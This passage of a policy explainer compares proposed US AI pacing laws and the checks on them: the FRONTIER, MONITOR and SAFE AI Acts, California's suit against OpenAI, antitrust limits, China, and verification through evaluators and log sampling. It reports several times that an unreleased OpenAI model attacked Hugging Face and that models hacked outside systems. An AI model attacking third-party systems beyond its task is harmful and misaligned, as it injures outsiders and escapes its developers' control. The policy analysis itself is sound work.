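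The law would set a minimum standard, so states could adopt stricter rules in most areas. It would also leave existing liability in place, so a company that complied could still have to pay for harm it carelessly caused. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters it already covers. Companies often object to having to follow many different state laws. That is a good reason to use the same definitions and reporting forms everywhere, but it doesn't require giving up stricter safety rules.

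### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals that had reached Congress by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place, and none has become law.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a dangerous model, but a company might not know in advance what requirements its model had to meet. This flexibility could help while tests are improving quickly, but it also gives companies more room to argue that a decision is unfair.

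Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This rule differs most from a power to block models when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose companies finish two models a month and the regulator can examine only one. After six months, six models would be waiting under an approval rule, whereas six would be on the market unexamined if the regulator could only block models. Requiring approval protects the public better when the regulator is overworked, but it makes the regulator's delays more harmful to everyone who would benefit from a safe model.

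Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers, such as the attack on Hugging Face by an unreleased model.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which makes it the closest of the three to a pacing law. But most of its measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it, and in Gan's scenario three racing labs go through the whole takeoff period in that time.

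Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. Any bill that has not passed by then must start again in the new Congress. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a strong law would need either his agreement or many Republican votes.

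### California's suit against OpenAI

Liability applies after harm has happened. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

What OpenAI knew beforehand could therefore matter a great deal. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If California can prove this in court, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents it would never have published.

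The threat of such suits could make every US developer more careful without any agreement among them. But liability tends to punish near misses too lightly. Suppose a company runs a test that has a 99% chance of doing $1 million of damage and a 1% chance of doing $100 billion. The expected damage is about $1 billion, but 99 times out of 100 the company pays for only $1 million. Amodei thinks the attack on Hugging Face did very little economic damage, so compensation based on that damage would be a poor measure of the danger. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its agents might do more than compensation.

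The SAFE AI Act's liability rule, as Transformer describes it, may reach further than the one Amodei proposes. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, while the Act might also make them pay when an agent attacks someone despite its developer's care. That would give developers a reason to avoid tests that nobody yet knows how to run safely.

The table compares these instruments.

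| Instrument | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing about speed | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty | Signed in September 2026 |
| Amodei's five principles | Training, release and the use of new models to build the next | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Testers could block training or release | Outline of a law |
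| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models, without binding federal standards | A new federal regulator | The regulator could block the model | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models without approval | A new federal regulator | The regulator could block the model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models and, if the government chooses, the growth of capabilities | A new federal regulator, with evaluators inside companies | The regulator could block the model, and victims could hold the developer liable | Discussion draft |
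| California's suit | Nothing in advance | A court | OpenAI could have to pay or change its practices | Filed in November 2026 |

### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Critics including the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow suspect that leading AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. Rules can do this. If evaluations and audits cost $50 million a year, they would take up 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% at one that earns $500 million.

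Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter burdens on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This protects most start-ups, but not the most important challenger, which would face the full expense just as it caught up with the leaders. The government could pay for that company's first evaluations, or charge every company in proportion to its spending on computing power.

A waiting period affects competition differently from paperwork. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so it delays the leader while others catch up. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to propose this rule. Capability thresholds are more open to suspicion because, if nobody may build anything stronger than today's best model, the company that sells it keeps its customers and no longer faces its most dangerous competitors.

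Working out which companies would lose time or money under a rule is therefore a better way to judge its effects than looking at the motives of the people proposing it.

### Companies setting their own rules

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise the plan whenever it got in the way. He doubts that evaluators inside the company would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects an evaluator earning a fifth of that to apply for a job there eventually. If evaluators are paid a similar amount, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, which collapsed in a fraud scandal.

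This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators. It is weaker against Amodei's November outline, which makes evaluators a legal requirement and lets testers block a model. Karpf wrote two months before that outline appeared.

Bank regulation also offers solutions to the problem of pay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, pays its examiners from mandatory fees on those banks. US law also makes some senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. An AI law could include both rules, and could let a regulator choose each company's evaluators. Companies could still lobby over the details, so legislators would need technical advice from people the companies don't employ.

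### Antitrust law

AI companies may break the law by agreeing to slow down together. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new products could look like an agreement to restrict supply. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

Good intentions may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978, an engineers' professional association told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition was in the public interest. Informal approval from officials isn't a defense either. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the court found that the companies would have had no immunity even if government employees had tacitly approved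 their scheme. Trump's signature on the accord therefore wouldn't protect a side agreement on release dates.

Antitrust law still allows each company to slow down on its own and to respond to what it sees its rivals do, as long as they have not agreed to act together. Joint work on safety standards, which the accord calls for, is less legally risky than agreeing on a launch date. Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows them all. A law that imposes the limit directly would remove most of the antitrust risk, since each company would be obeying the government rather than a deal with its rivals. Congress could instead exempt specific safety agreements and require a regulator to approve each one, so that companies couldn't use them to fix prices.

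Antitrust law is a good reason to involve the government in setting a common pace, but it does little to excuse a company that could delay its own model and hasn't.

### China and open weights

A US law wouldn't bind developers in China. When Amodei called for a slowdown, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused US organizations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow its AI development, White reports. Around the same time, China's minister of state security warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. China's leaders may therefore want some limits for their own reasons, though not necessarily a slower pace.

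Anthropic argues that democracies have a large lead in computing power because of their own innovation and US export controls. Amodei thinks the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills that would tighten those controls, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls because it would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

The US lead leaves some room for waits, but not much. If each 60-day wait delayed US companies by the full 60 days and Chinese companies kept going, three to six waits would use up the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives as the usual maximum. With 90-day waits, two to four would be enough. The six waits in Häggström's example would fit only if each lasted 60 days and the lead were 12 months. A US law could therefore delay US companies by several months without help from China, but a delay of a year or more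 would probably require slower progress in China too, through export controls or an agreement.

Open weights make the time gained by slowing AI development even more valuable for defense, because no US regulator can recall a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro once its weights are public. The government could stop US cloud companies from hosting a dangerous foreign model, but it could not stop every criminal from running a private copy. Slower frontier development would still delay the next step in capability, giving defenders more time to repair software.

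Talks between the U.S. and China have settled very little about pace. At a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. It could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

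Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't describe any, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control." The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. Neither government has announced a limit on training or release, or a way to check whether the other is keeping to one.

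### Checking a speed limit

A speed limit is useful only if somebody can tell when a company exceeds it, and capability is hard to measure precisely. Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for a single model is about nine points wide. If the law allowed six points of progress a year, a company could exceed the limit by half and plausibly blame measurement error. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A more precise number would help, but a model's skill at predicting text may be a poor guide to whether it will attack another company's computers.

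A 60-day wait is easier to enforce than a limit on capability because dates and records are easier to check. An evaluator with access to a company's systems can see when a training run ended and which model wrote the code for later experiments. The hardest cases would involve work with two purposes. Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security research during the 14 days, and if the model finds an error in the training software in that research, fixing it may also make the next model stronger. The company could log every such use and let evaluators examine a random sample.

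Sampling can work well even if evaluators review only a small share of the records. If 2% of the logged uses break the rule, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Sampling won't catch uses that the company never logs, so evaluators also need to compare the logs with the computing power the company used. Employees who can report violations safely would provide another check.

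Checks on a foreign government would be much harder than checks at home, since its evaluators may not be independent and outsiders may not know where all its data centers are. Countries therefore shouldn't wait for perfect verification before acting at home. A domestic law can begin with checks that already work, and countries can use the results when they negotiate.

### How to read a pacing proposal

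A reader can judge a new accord, bill or company promise in six steps.

1. Find out which activity it would delay: training, internal research, release, or none of them. The White House accord delays none of them.
2. Add up the delay in days. A short wait can matter if it applies to every new model, and a long one may do little if companies can keep working on the same research in other ways.
3. List who has to comply, then consider how soon a company or country outside the rule could overtake them.
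4. Look for who checks compliance, who pays them, and whether they can publish a bad result or stop a model without the company's permission.
5. Compare the penalty with the gain from breaking the rule. A company that expects to earn $100 million by releasing a month early can simply pay a $10 million fine.
6. Read the start date and the exit clauses. A strict limit achieves little if it begins after the models it was meant for, or if the company that has to obey it can decide when it ends.
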